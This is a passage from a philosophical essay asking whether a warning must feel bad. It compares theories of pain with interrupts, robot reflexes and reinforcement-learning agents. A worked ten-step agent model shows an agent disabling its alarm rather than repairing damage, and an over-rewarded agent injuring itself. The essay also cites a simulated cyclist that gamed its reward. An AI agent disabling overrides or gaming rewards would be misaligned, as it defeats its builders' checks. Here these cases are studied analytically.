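Barlassina and Hayward argue that the first thing people in pain want is to get rid of the pain. Martínez thinks this misdescribes the experience. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that people who try to examine their sensation of blue find only the blue. Martínez says that someone who tries to examine a pain in her ankle likewise finds only the ankle and the need to do something about it. He also argues from evolution that acting to end a pain would help an animal only if it also dealt with the threat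 to the animal's body. On the usual theories of how signals get their meaning, the command conveyed by pain would therefore be about the body rather than the pain.

But if pain is only a message about the body, it is puzzling that people take painkillers. According to Plutarch, King Tigranes cut off the head of the first messenger who told him that his enemy Lucullus was coming. On this view of pain, taking a painkiller looks almost as foolish.

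Martínez replies that pain is often like spam. Its demand may persist when we have already met it or can't meet it. This is harmful because the pain competes with other tasks for attention and can lead to insomnia and depression, so it can be reasonable to silence it. Barlassina and Hayward object that people often try to get rid of a pain at once, before they have found out whether they can do anything more about the injury. Martínez attributes this to anxiety-based coping mechanisms that aren't specific to pain.

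If the comparison with spam is right, we want to be rid of pain partly because it interrupts us. A painless alarm that kept prompting people to do something impossible would interrupt them in much the same way. They would therefore have a similar reason to silence it, and that reason wouldn't show that the alarm felt bad.

Bain (2011), in *The Imperative View of Pain*, doubts that commands can explain unpleasantness. He thinks that commands, like mere dispositions to act, can't account for how an unpleasant pain gives someone a reason to act. A soldier may be unable to ignore a sergeant's order, but receiving the order doesn't by itself have to feel bad.

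### Pain as an evaluation or a frustrated wish

According to Bain's theory, evaluativism, a pain is unpleasant because it represents the condition of part of the body as bad for the person. On this theory, a signal that directs attention to a foot, however insistently, is unpleasant only if it also represents what is happening in the foot as bad for the person.

This still allows for painless warnings. The point of a warning is that something bad has happened or might happen, but people can learn about a danger without experiencing it the way they experience pain. A patient who reads an alarming blood test knows that something in his body is bad for him, but the test result doesn't hurt.

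Mitchell (2024), in *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, argues that representing a bodily condition as bad isn't enough to make an experience unpleasant, because the person also has to be aware of the condition in a distinctive bodily and emotional way. He gives the example of a doctor who pricks a patient's toe to test for a spinal injury. Seeing the prick without feeling it is very different from feeling it, although both experiences are about the same toe. So a warning could perhaps convey that something is bad without the kind of awareness that makes pain unpleasant.

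Some evaluativists distinguish less sharply between the evaluation and the feeling. De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025), in *Expanding Evaluativism*, identify the evaluative part of pain with its valence. On their view, pain that presents itself as bad for someone already has negative valence. But the negative valence comes from the evaluation, and a signal can demand attention without containing an evaluation.

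In *Not Only a Messenger* (2019), Hilla Jacobson argues that painfulness consists in a frustrated attitude toward the bodily condition that the pain represents. A cook who feels a cut wants her finger not to be cut, but her experience represents it as cut. This suggests that the timing of a warning could matter. An alarm that stopped the cook just before the knife reached her finger wouldn't represent the damage as having happened, so it needn't frustrate that desire, though it might still frighten her.

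### Whether pain demands attention because of how it feels

Another possibility is that unpleasantness is a feeling that all pains share, and that no command, evaluation or wish can explain it. Fortier (2025), in *How the Attention-Demandingness of Pain Favors Felt-Quality Accounts*, argues that pain's demand on attention supports this view over attitudinal theories, which deny that pains share such a feeling. Fortier objects that attitudinal theories count some experiences that don't demand attention as pains, can't identify what makes pains demand attention, and can't explain why pain can be distinctively hard to ignore.

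Attitudinal theorists can reply that a strong desire for a sensation to stop might take hold of attention, as the shopper's desire does. They could also adopt Burgess's account, which explains why some pains are hard to ignore without relying on a particular theory of badness. And it isn't obvious that every pain has to demand much attention, since volunteers in several experiments reported pain that had no measurable effect on how well they did a task.

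Even if Fortier is right that pain demands attention because of how it feels, this doesn't help the definitional argument. It doesn't follow that anything else that demands attention must have the same feeling. O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012), in *Painful Reasons*, reject theories that treat hurtfulness as an unanalysable quality, but they agree that pain has its effects because it hurts, and not the other way round.

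In *Painfulness is not a quale*, Austen Clark thinks of painfulness as a compulsion rather than a felt quality, or quale, such as the redness of red. People in pain want it to stop, have an incentive to do whatever they can to reduce it, and are gratified when it ends. Clark grants that pain also has special sensory qualities of its own. But if painfulness is nothing more than this compulsion, a signal that compelled someone in the same way would be painful even if it had none of the sensory qualities of a burn or a cramp.

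Of these theories, Clark's gives the definitional argument the most support. But the compulsion he describes includes wanting the pain itself to stop, and a signal that compelled people only to deal with the danger would not produce that desire. He counts being unable to think about anything else as only one part of suffering, which can also include the frustrated desire for the pain to end and anguish at the thought that it never will.

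### Suffering as a conflict over attention

Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has proposed that suffering is a conflict between two or more of the brain's mechanisms for allocating attention, according to Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI. On this theory, pain is only a signal to pay attention to something, and suffering begins when different mechanisms pull attention in different directions.

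Sotala describes wanting to attend a meeting he had organised when he had already promised to be somewhere else. Part of his mind kept reminding him what a good opportunity the meeting was, and another part that people were expecting him elsewhere. Once he had considered both messages and decided that his promise mattered more, most of his frustration went away. Acknowledging physical pain didn't make it disappear, but he found that being curious about what it felt like usually reduced the suffering, and sometimes ended it if the pain was mild.

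These are one person's observations of his own mind over a few weeks, so they are weak evidence for a general theory. They also don't show that the conflict caused the suffering. Making a decision may have helped because it ended his uncertainty, or because he stopped thinking about what he would miss.

Sotala himself notes that a hard game can draw his attention to several things at once without making him suffer. He suggests this may be because the mechanisms take turns smoothly, or more likely because there is no emotional urgency. He thinks all suffering involves a conflict over attention, but he isn't sure that every such conflict is suffering, which is what the definitional argument requires. If people can have a conflict over attention without suffering, an alarm that causes one doesn't have to make them suffer.

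Extreme agony casts doubt on the other half of the theory, that all suffering involves a conflict. Severe pain can leave someone unable to think about anything else. Nothing then competes with the pain for attention, so the conflict should be over, but the suffering is at its worst. A moderate headache during an important exam might involve much more conflict, but few people would prefer the agony.

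When a reader asked about suffering as terrible as that of a concentration camp, Sotala replied that a prisoner's mind keeps insisting that something must stop while recognising that it can't be stopped. That may describe despair quite well, but it doesn't explain the agony of a patient who knows that a painkiller will start to work in ten minutes. Sotala's answer also assumes that the prisoner wants the pain to stop, when the theory was supposed to explain what is so bad about the pain.

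### Displeasure that holds attention

A proposal from an online discussion accounts for agony more easily. It defines suffering as displeasure plus involuntary attention to that displeasure. Agony is then extreme displeasure that takes up all of a person's attention, and a slight discomfort that is easy to ignore is hardly suffering.

A headache shows why attention to pain has to be involuntary. Dwelling on a headache is unpleasant, so people who attended only to what they found rewarding would almost never think about it. People try to think about other things, but their attention keeps returning to the headache.

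Involuntary attention doesn't have to be unpleasant. A watch that beeps every ten minutes in a quiet room will catch its owner's attention each time. Depending on what the beep means to her, she may find it irritating or be pleased that she is making progress. Displeasure is therefore separate from the demand on attention, and a signal that held attention without displeasure would not be suffering.

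Another participant in the discussion objected that unpleasantness sometimes drives attention away, as when people avoid thinking about something embarrassing. This person proposed instead that suffering combines unpleasantness with desire, meaning the pull things have on our attention because they matter to us.

Some evidence suggests that this pull can separate from pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it. Suppressing the brain's dopamine system can make people want cocaine less without reducing the pleasure they report from it. An overactive "wanting" system can even make a rat repeatedly seek out painful electric shocks. It is less certain whether pain can keep its pull on attention without being unpleasant, as a painless alarm would require.

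### Borrowed pain and lost control

In *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, Aapo Hyvärinen suggests two explanations for why interrupts cause so much suffering. One is that they probably use something like the pain signalling system. Pain is an ancient way of getting the whole mind's attention, so emotions such as fear and disgust may have come to use the same system for the same purpose.

This would help explain why fear hurts, but not why pain does. It is also a suggestion about evolutionary history. If emotions came to use the pain system because it already existed, they might have evolved some other way to get attention under a different history. Hyvärinen sets pleasant emotions aside, but joyful news and erotic pictures also interrupt people, and it is hard to see why pleasant emotions would need the pain system to do that.

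He also suggests that interrupts cause suffering by reducing people's control over their minds. People can't switch off fear at will, for example, because it often has to interrupt their conscious thinking. He regards suffering as fundamentally a matter of frustration, and people who can't keep their attention on a plan are more likely to fail at it. Interruptions are especially annoying when someone is absorbed in an enjoyable and worthwhile activity.

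This also applies to painless signals, unlike the idea about borrowing. Like Inzlicht and colleagues' theory of conflict, it is a reason to expect people to find an overriding alarm somewhat unpleasant.

But the frustration would depend on what the alarm interrupted. An interruption would frustrate a violinist in the middle of a concerto far more than a man waiting for a bus with nothing to do. If pain were bad because it takes away control of attention, a burn should also bother the violinist much more. It may well bother the man at the bus stop more, because he has nothing to take his mind off it.

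## Whether staying cautious requires a warning that feels bad

Losing control of attention frustrates a violinist but hardly bothers a man waiting at a bus stop, yet both will look after a burnt hand. So if a warning has to feel bad, this frustration probably isn't the reason. A more promising reason is that people often ignore warnings when they can.

Suppose a roofer twists her knee with an hour's work left and rain on the way. If all she received was the information that her knee was damaged, she could weigh it against the rain, the customer and her wages, and she might well decide to finish the roof. The necessity argument generalises from cases like hers:

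1. An agent with competing goals will sometimes discount a warning that it is free to weigh against them.
2. In an emergency, discounting the warning is too dangerous.
3. So the warning must either cost the agent something while it goes unheeded, or leave the agent no choice about responding.
4. Either way, the warning is aversive.

This claim is about practical necessity. Even if all four statements are true, they show only that the warning is behaviourally aversive, not that it feels bad.

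In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern defends a version of the argument. Gwern accepts that pain doesn't logically have to be painful, but thinks a painless substitute would too easily let people harm themselves. The essay compares people to companies, whose managers can judge their plans by any measure, such as daily users. A company that keeps losing money will still go bankrupt, whatever its managers believe. Pain similarly checks a person's plans against the state of their skin, muscles and joints.

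Gwern uses this idea to criticise a mind imagined by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, which would enjoy running across hot desert sand to reach water because running was the best thing to do. If the sand were hotter than expected, or there were no water, a mind that enjoyed carrying out its plan might keep running until it was crippled. This is a good reason to want a check that doesn't depend on the plan being right, but a weaker reason to want the check to hurt. A mechanism that measured the damage to the runner's feet and stopped her at a certain point would also work independently of her plan.

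Gwern also allows that a machine that could plan every movement perfectly might not need pain that feels bad, and that an amoeba with no real choices to make might not need it either. So the argument applies to agents that can reason their way into ignoring a warning but can't be trusted to judge when they should.

### Warnings that people can ignore

Experience with artificial alarms supports the first premise. Hospital staff who hear too many alarms can become slower to respond to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a nurse hears 100 alarms in a shift, 95 of them false, and takes two minutes to check each one. She spends 190 minutes checking on patients who are fine. After a few such shifts, she may start finishing other jobs before she checks. Usually nothing will be wrong, but she will be late for the five patients who need her.

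Less sensitive alarms would interrupt less often but might miss some of those five patients. As the smoke detector principle implies, the best setting depends on how much harm false alarms and missed patients each cause. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* adds that no setting is best for everyone, because that harm varies between people and situations.

The chapter also argues that weakening interrupts until they stopped disturbing people would make them useless, like switching off a fire alarm because it is too loud. But loudness makes the alarm hard to miss and also makes staying in the building unpleasant. A factory could instead wire its alarm to cut power to the machines, so that nobody could keep working at them even if the alarm sounded pleasant.

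The surgeon Paul Brand worked on artificial alarms for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Gwern reports that the alarms used gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the system also gave electric shocks, patients switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

If the first premise is true, we would expect patients to ignore the warnings, as they did. The shocks are harder for a defender of painful warnings to explain, because they presumably felt bad and the patients still switched them off. The obvious weakness was that the patients could do this. A painless glove that automatically let go of a hot pan, and that the patient couldn't turn off, might have protected the hand better than a painful glove with a switch.

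### Cost and force

Under the third premise, the warning may either leave the agent free to ignore it but worse off for doing so, or force the agent to respond whether or not it would have chosen to.

The human body handles many emergencies by forcing a response. People blink when something flies at their eyes and pull a hand away from a hot stove before thinking. Gwern points out that people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe. In *Evolution of Pain*, McGinn asks why the body doesn't also respond to a stubbed toe by quickly withdrawing the foot, without any agony.

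This is awkward for the necessity argument, which relies on emergencies to show that a warning can't be left to the agent's judgement. As a danger becomes more urgent, the case for a warning that overrides that judgement gets stronger, but a bad feeling has less time to influence a decision.

Much of pain's influence comes from making actions harder to do, but people can still do them if they have a good enough reason. As Gwern notes, people go to the gym, get vaccinated and, in extreme cases, saw off a trapped hand to save their lives.

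The fourth premise is plausible for penalties, since an agent will try to avoid a penalty if it can, but less plausible for force. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Gary Drescher observes that a sneeze can be very hard to suppress, but people don't find the tingle before it strongly unpleasant. He suggests that a sensation counts as painful or pleasurable if it inclines us to plan to avoid it or seek it out, and that we have no strong inclination to do either with sneezes.

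But a sneeze takes only a second, so people rarely miss much. If sneezing took an hour, people would probably go to some trouble to avoid it. A defender could therefore say that a forced response to a serious injury will always be aversive because of what the agent has to give up. A simple model can test this.

### An agent with ten steps

Imagine an agent that acts for ten steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends working. Just before it starts, it suffers damage that sets off an alarm. Repairing the damage takes three steps and silencing the alarm takes one, and the agent can't work while doing either. The damage doesn't reduce the agent's reward, though it matters to whoever built the agent. The agent always chooses the option with the highest total reward.

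The table compares three kinds of alarm. The first imposes a penalty of 5 for every step on which it sounds, including the steps spent repairing the damage or silencing the alarm. The second forces the agent to make the repair but imposes no penalty. The third also forces the repair but rewards the agent for it.

| Alarm | What the agent does | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works throughout | 10 × 1 | 10 |
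| Penalty of 5 | Ignores the alarm | 10 × (1 − 5) | −40 |
| Penalty of 5 | Repairs the damage, then works | 3 × (−5) + 7 × 1 | −8 |
| Penalty of 5 | Silences the alarm, then works | 1 × (−5) + 9 × 1 | 4 |
| Forced repair | Repairs the damage, then works | 3 × 0 + 7 × 1 | 7 |
| Forced repair, paid 1 a step | Repairs the damage, then works | 3 × 1 + 7 × 1 | 10 |
| Forced repair, paid 2 a step | Repairs the damage, then works | 3 × 2 + 7 × 1 | 13 |

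The penalty makes repairing the damage much better than ignoring the alarm, but silencing the alarm is better still. So the agent silences it and goes back to work without repairing the damage, much as Brand's patients did.

A larger penalty would make this worse. The penalty continues until the alarm stops, so the agent prefers whatever stops the alarm soonest. Silencing the alarm is 12 units better than making the repair when the penalty is 5, and 102 units better when it is 50. A painful alarm therefore gives this agent a reason to make the repair only if there is no quicker way to stop the alarm.

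For most animals, relieving pain probably doesn't conflict with protecting the injury, since they have no painkillers and often can't get relief except by protecting the injured part. People have other ways to get relief, so the two can conflict. The osteoarthritis patients who took anti-inflammatory drugs and damaged their joints faster may be an example, although they also had good reasons to want relief.

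The forced repair solves this problem without a penalty. The agent still ends up with 7 instead of 10, because it loses three steps of work. It would disconnect the alarm in advance if that took one step, and would then end up with 9. So far the fourth premise holds, because the alarm is behaviourally aversive even though it carries no penalty.

But the builder can remove this aversion by giving the agent a reward of 1 for each step of the repair. The total is then 10, the same as the agent would have received without an alarm. The alarm still stops its work every time, but the agent has no reason to avoid it, and disconnecting it would waste a step. So the fourth premise is false as a claim about all possible agents, because a warning can override what an agent is doing without being aversive, even in the behavioural sense.

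A reward of 2 a step is too high. The agent would then gain from alarms and would have a reason to damage itself if it could. Even if damaging itself used up a step, it would finish with 12. Gwern quotes a similar warning from lecture notes by the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, that an agent rewarded for repairing injuries would injure itself to repair them. Something like this has happened in simulations. Gwern mentions a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for getting closer to a target but not penalised for moving away, and that learned to circle the target.

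The reward for an interruption therefore has to match what the agent loses by being interrupted, which would be difficult for natural selection to arrange. An animal that stops to lick its paw loses almost nothing if it is resting, but loses a meal if it is hunting. An animal that is rewarded too little for the interruption will dislike its alarms, while one that is rewarded too much may seek out injuries. Too much reward is usually more dangerous than too little, so we might expect evolved alarms to be somewhat aversive even if they took over attention by force.

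In the model, the mechanism that stops the agent's work is separate from the value the agent places on being stopped, so a builder can change the value without weakening the mechanism. Neither determines whether the agent feels anything.

The sign of a reward can mislead us about whether a warning feels bad. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), which Gwern quotes at length, Brian Tomasik describes how adding the same large constant to the reward on every step doesn't change the behavior of an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps. If we add 6 to every step in the example with a penalty of 5, the totals for ignoring the alarm, making the repair and silencing the alarm become 20, 52 and 64. No step has a negative reward any more, but the agent still silences the alarm.

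Tomasik thinks it would be absurd if the difference between happiness and suffering depended on whether the numbers had minus signs. Schubert makes the same point about a robot whose rewards have been shifted in this way. The robot would still yell for help when injured, so it seems the shift wouldn't remove its pain, if it had any. By the same reasoning, the agent that earns 10 with a forced repair might be content, miserable or unable to feel anything.

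### How much a warning has to hurt

If a warning works by deterring us, it has to be strong enough to outweigh the temptation to carry on. But pain often seems far worse than that requires. McGinn imagines aliens who scream at a graze and spend a week in bed after stubbing a toe. They would be very careful not to get hurt, but we would think them badly designed, and he asks whether humans are so different.

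The agent with ten steps shows how large the excess can be. If it can't silence the alarm, repairing the damage is better than ignoring the alarm whenever the penalty is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent makes the repair because it earns 5.5 that way and 5 otherwise. With a penalty of 5, it still makes the repair but ends up with −8.

However, a penalty of 0.5 is enough only because the reward for work is so small. If the work earned 20 a step, even a penalty of 5 would fail, because the agent would earn 150 by ignoring the alarm and only 125 by making the repair. A penalty of 5 is far larger than the agent usually needs, but it works as long as the work earns less than about 11.7 a step, which is more than ten times the usual reward.

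McGinn's insurance policy theory has the same structure. He imagines children who keep playing near a live electric rail, although several have died and ordinary punishments haven't kept them away, so the headmaster threatens them with twenty lashes. In McGinn's story, the rail is so attractive and so deadly that nothing less will work, though an outsider might think the threat sadistic. An injury can be just as deadly for an animal in the wild.

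This explains some severe pains better than others. It fits a burn or a broken leg, where the animal can still do something to prevent further harm. It doesn't explain why cancer hurts so much when the patient can do nothing about it, or why people can be tortured. As McGinn points out, a warrior who couldn't be tortured would surely be a better warrior. A defender of the explanation can answer that the same system produces both useful and useless pains, and that evolution may have had no easy way to remove only the useless ones.

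Even where severe pain is useful, this may be because the body relies on a penalty instead of forcing repair. Forced repair works equally well whether the reward for working is 1 or 20, so it doesn't need a large penalty to outweigh a high reward. A larger penalty also means an agent can gain more by silencing the alarm.

### Pain as the price of a bid

A warning that forces an agent to stop does so even when stopping is a mistake, for example when an injured animal is fleeing a predator. If the warning only weighs against carrying on, the agent can continue when it has a good enough reason. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, give the example of someone carrying a cooking pot that turns out to be very hot. They want to drop it, but are confident that this would be much worse than a burnt palm, so they hold on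 until they have put it back on the stove.

Kolodny and colleagues first rule out the more obvious functions of felt pain. A reflex can pull a hand away from a thorn without any feeling. Learning to avoid thorns and working out which action led to the injury require only information. A self-driving car could be designed to value avoiding danger and act accordingly, apparently without feeling anything. They conclude that if the feeling of pain has a function of its own, it must be something other than providing information or motivation.

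Kolodny and colleagues look for this function in the biology of costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a good tail, so the tail gives a peahen reliable evidence of his quality. Chicks use up energy by begging loudly for food, and this use of energy may help keep the signal reliable. They suggest that something similar happens inside the brain.

In Kolodny and colleagues' model, the brain contains many "actors", each promoting its own plan for what the body should do. When someone reaches into a bramble thicket for blackberries, one actor might promote pushing through the thorns and another pulling back. The actors have to bid for control, and every bid has the same price. Each actor pays from a kind of account that reflects how much confidence its plans have earned. Another part of the brain, the "critic", later compares the result with the actor's confidence and the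 damage done, and the actor gains or loses accordingly. Kolodny and colleagues identify pain with paying the price of the bid.

Suppose each bid costs 5 and two actors start with 12 each. One has a good plan that brings in 8 each time, so it has 15 after its first bid and 18 after its second. The other has a bad plan that brings in nothing, so after two bids it has 2 left and can't afford a third. Charging for bids has removed an overconfident actor from the competition without anyone having to check its claims in advance.

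Kolodny and colleagues think the actors may be loops of nerve cells connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia and the thalamus. Researchers have distinguished about 50 such loops in the mouse. If the loops are the actors, they should keep a record of their bidding strength that pain lowers and pleasure restores, separate from the brain's record of rewards. Adding a similar penalty to an artificial learning system should also improve its performance. The paper doesn't test either prediction.

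If the proposal is right, it strengthens the third premise by explaining why a brain might impose a penalty instead of just passing on information. But it doesn't show that the brain had to work this way. Kolodny and colleagues write that pain "isn't necessarily" more effective than a direct connection that suppresses bad plans. They suggest that pain may have arisen by chance and then been impossible for evolution to reverse. Noisy begging can similarly persist among chicks because a chick that stopped while its siblings carried on would get less food. This makes pain look more like a historical accident than a necessity, although they also argue that it makes behaviour more flexible.

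They also don't argue that the loss has to be felt. On the theory of consciousness they favour, feelings are just certain patterns in how a system's state changes over time, and the loss would produce the right pattern. Someone who doesn't already accept that theory has little reason to agree, since a bank balance can fall from 12 to 7 without anybody suffering.

Charging every actor the same price also favours actors whose plans have worked before, because they can best afford it, and past success isn't always a good guide to a new danger. If a climber had ignored a sore shoulder a dozen times without injury, the actor in favour of ignoring it again could easily afford the price, even if this time the tendon was about to tear.

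Other theories of why feelings evolved give them a simpler function. *The value of consciousness* proposes that feelings indicate roughly how good or bad an animal's situation is for its survival and reproduction, so that it can act well without understanding why. *Consciousness at sea* describes the philosopher Walter Veit's related view that pleasure and pain evolved as a common scale for choosing between actions. A single scale makes it easier for an animal with a sore foot and an empty stomach to compare resting with looking for food.

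These theories explain why a warning would have negative valence, since danger has to appear somewhere on the scale. But they face the objection that Kolodny and colleagues raise against informational accounts. A machine can compare resting and eating by assigning a number to each, and it isn't obvious why the numbers would have to be felt.

### Three jobs of pain

The necessity argument is about stopping an agent immediately, but pain also makes people protect an injury while it heals and teaches them what to avoid in the future. A painless alarm might do one of these jobs well and another badly.

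The argument applies only to a warning's immediate override of attention. Its second premise depends on emergencies, in which a warning can force a response without imposing a penalty.

Healing is different because it is slow and rarely urgent. Gwern quotes the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall on Miss C., a woman who felt no pain. As a child she got third-degree burns from kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of the window. She also apparently didn't shift her weight when she stood or turn over in her sleep. Her surgeon blamed this for the damage to her knees, hip and spine. No single night in the same position was an emergency, but the harm built up over the years.

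According to Gwern, members of an Italian family, the Marsilis, have a mutation that partly impairs their sense of pain. They feel useful pain, but only briefly, and have suffered broken bones and other substantial damage. This suggests that brief pain isn't enough to prevent such injuries, although the mutation may also have made their pain weaker.

A warning that an animal can't override is poorly suited to protecting an injury for weeks, because an animal that couldn't move until its leg had healed might die of thirst. A warning that only discouraged it from putting weight on the leg would let it limp to water when it had to and rest at other times. McGinn suggests a similar explanation in *Evolution of Pain*, that animals may need pain to behave flexibly while they manage a broken bone or a burn, but he finds it hard to see why this has to be true.

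Healing may therefore provide a better argument than emergencies do for a warning that feels bad. The second premise would have to be that ignoring many small warnings is too dangerous, rather than that ignoring one is. But even then, the warning would need to feel bad only when the animal used the injured part. If a sprained ankle hurt under weight but never at rest, the pain would protect the joint without keeping anyone awake.

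Learning also seems to require some kind of penalty. The agent that receives full reward for a forced repair gets 10 whether or not it is damaged, so it has no reason to avoid damage next time. Tomasik makes a similar point about food poisoning. Vomiting may be the best response once someone has eaten spoiled food, but the experience should still be negative so that they avoid eating it again.

But the loss can come from the damage instead of the alarm. Suppose the agent loses 4 units when it is damaged, then is forced to make repairs, which earn it 1 unit a step. It ends up with 6 units instead of the 10 it would have had without the damage, so it has a good reason to be careful. It has no reason to disconnect the alarm, because that would leave it with only 5. This agent stops when it is damaged and tries to avoid further damage, but doesn't mind the alarm.

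For a person, the equivalent might be a single sharp pang at the moment of injury, followed by a painless alarm that was just as hard to ignore. The pang would still feel bad, but only for a second, whereas the pain of a broken leg can last for weeks.

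## How interrupts in computers, robots and AI agents compare with pain

Computers have alarms that programs can't block and that cause no pain. Engineers have to decide separately what sets off these alarms, what they stop, who can switch them off and what happens afterwards. In pain these features usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them require a bad feeling.

### Inside a processor

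Suppose a computer is adding up a long column of figures when someone presses a key. The keyboard's controller sends the processor a signal called an interrupt request. The processor finishes its current instruction, then saves its place in the program and whatever else it needs to resume the sum. It looks up the handler, a short routine that programmers wrote in advance for this kind of event. The handler identifies the key and clears the request. The processor then restores what it saved, continues the sum and gets the same result as it would have without the interruption.

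People resume their tasks less cleanly than computers do. In a study by Van Ryckeghem and colleagues, students were still slower on the trial after a shock, even though it had ended. But people also rely on responses prepared in advance. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* notes that fear launches hard-wired actions such as freezing or fleeing. An agent could hardly learn these by trial and error, because by the time it discovered that a situation was lethal, it would be too late to respond.

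Most interrupts are maskable, meaning the operating system can make them wait. It might do this while updating its list of running programs, since an interruption partway through could corrupt the list. A non-maskable interrupt gets through anyway, and designers reserve it for events such as a serious memory fault. However, it guarantees only that the handler will run, not that the handler will protect the system. If a programmer has left the handler empty, the processor will pause its current program and then resume it without doing anything about the fault.

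Interrupts also have priority levels. A power-failure warning can interrupt the handler for a key press, but a key press has to wait until the computer has dealt with the warning.

Sometimes a program gets stuck and nothing sends an interrupt request. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, which resets the computer if it counts down to zero. A healthy program keeps restarting the countdown, so the timer runs out when the program gets stuck. The watchdog can therefore force a response without detecting what has gone wrong.

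### The Mars Pathfinder resets

A priority system can fail even when every task has a sensible rank. The best-known case is Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft that landed in July 1997. Within days, its computer began resetting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, later explained why.

A high-priority task managed the flow of data around the spacecraft, and a low-priority task collected weather readings. Both used the same shared resource, and a lock ensured that only one could use it at a time. Occasionally, the following happened:

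1. The weather task took the lock.
2. The data task needed the lock and had to wait.
3. Medium-priority tasks, such as communications, started to run. They outranked the weather task, so it stopped while still holding the lock.
4. The data task missed its deadline.
5. Another part of the software noticed the missed deadline and reset the computer.

Suppose the weather task needed the lock for 5 more milliseconds, the communications task ran for 200, and the data task had to finish within 125. The data task would wait 205 milliseconds and miss its deadline, even though it had a higher priority than the other two. Engineers call this priority inversion. The team reproduced the fault on Earth and fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The communications task could then no longer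 interrupt the weather task, and the wait in this example would fall to 5 milliseconds.

A high priority guarantees a task processor time but not the other resources it needs. People face the same problem. If a man's trouser leg catches fire while he is holding a baby, he has to put the baby down before he can beat out the flames, so putting the baby down becomes as urgent as putting out the fire.

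The resets also forced the spacecraft into a safe state without fixing the fault, and the rest of the day's work had to wait. An override that can't fix the problem may have to stop the agent repeatedly, much as chronic pain does.

### Robots with "pain" reflexes

Some roboticists describe their robots' alarms as pain. An early example is Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin's 2017 paper, *An Artificial Robot Nervous System to Teach Robots How to Feel Pain and Reflexively React to Potentially Damaging Contacts*. They fitted a robot arm with a touch-sensitive fingertip and sorted contacts into three classes. In "light pain", the arm drew back until the contact ended and then returned. In "moderate pain", it pulled away faster and further. In "severe pain", it went limp to avoid making any damage worse, and might need human help.

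Despite the title, the controller doesn't require the robot to feel anything. "Pain" here means a range of dangerous contact and the movement that follows it. As in the third response, a good override sometimes has to stop the agent without starting anything else, because a robot that may already be damaged can do more harm by moving.

*A Neuromorphic Robotic Electronic Skin with Active Pain and Injury Perception* (2025), by a team led from City University of Hong Kong, describes a robot skin that sends ordinary touches to the central processor as electrical pulses. If the pressure passes a preset threshold, the skin sends a stronger signal straight to the motors, and the arm pulls back without waiting for the processor. The skin also sends a regular pulse when nothing is touching it. A cut stops this pulse, and the robot uses the missing signal to locate the damage, much as a watchdog timer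 detects a fault when an expected signal doesn't arrive.

In the Hong Kong skin, "pain" means pressure above a threshold and "injury" means a missing pulse. Both are closer to nociception than to pain as the IASP defines it.

A robot can detect damage without having a reflex to respond to it. In *Multimodal Information Structuring with Single-Layer Soft Skins*, Hardman, Thuruthel and Iida (2025) describe a soft skin that can distinguish touches, heat and cuts from changes in how electricity flows through it. A robot could use these readings to protect itself, or it could record a cut and keep working.

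These reflexes deal with emergencies but not with healing or learning. A builder would have to add other mechanisms to make the robot use a damaged arm less for the next week or avoid whatever it ran into in future.

### Stopping when another plan is better

A learning agent can also interrupt itself by comparing the value of carrying on with the value of doing something else. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh give a rule for this in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). Their agents choose between options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as walking to a door.

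Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the total reward the agent can expect if it is in situation *s* and continues with option *o*. Let *V*(*s*) be the total it can expect if it drops the option and chooses afresh in its usual way. The agent should interrupt the option whenever

*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

The agent stops if continuing is worth 6 and choosing afresh is worth 8. Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the values are accurate, an agent that follows this rule does at least as well on average as one that always finishes its options. In one of their examples, an agent travels between landmarks on its way to a goal. It takes 600 steps if it must reach each landmark before turning towards the next, but 474 if it can turn early.

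This rule produces an unusually benign interrupt. The agent stops only when it expects to gain by stopping, so it has no reason to avoid being interrupted or to disable the mechanism. But the rule isn't a priority override, because an override puts one goal first without weighing it against the others.

Suppose a delivery robot's wheel is overheating. The robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel on time, or 7 if it stops to let the wheel cool and delivers late. If its rewards don't reflect the damage, it will carry on. If it loses 5 points for ruining the wheel, carrying on is worth only 5 and it will stop. But if an on-time delivery is worth 30 points and a late one is still worth 7, carrying on is worth 25, and the robot will ruin its wheel.

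An alarm that bypassed this comparison would cut power to the wheel regardless of the parcel's value. That would be a mistake if the parcel contained blood for an emergency transfusion, but a good idea if the robot tended to overestimate the value of its deliveries. The robot's estimates may be least reliable for serious damage, because it will rarely have been seriously damaged. Bypassing the comparison therefore makes most sense when the harm is severe, rare and hard to reverse.

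Pain seems to combine both approaches. In Kolodny and colleagues' example, the pain of carrying a hot pot interrupts the person before any comparison and forces them to consider the danger, but they can still decide to hold on.

### Telling a language model to stop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make an AI agent, developers connect the model to a program that passes it messages, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results.

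Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a calculation called attention. As the model processes a token, each of its many attention heads assigns a weight to each token so far and combines information from those tokens according to the weights. In "The cook dropped the pan because it was hot", a head processing "it" might give most of its weight to "pan".

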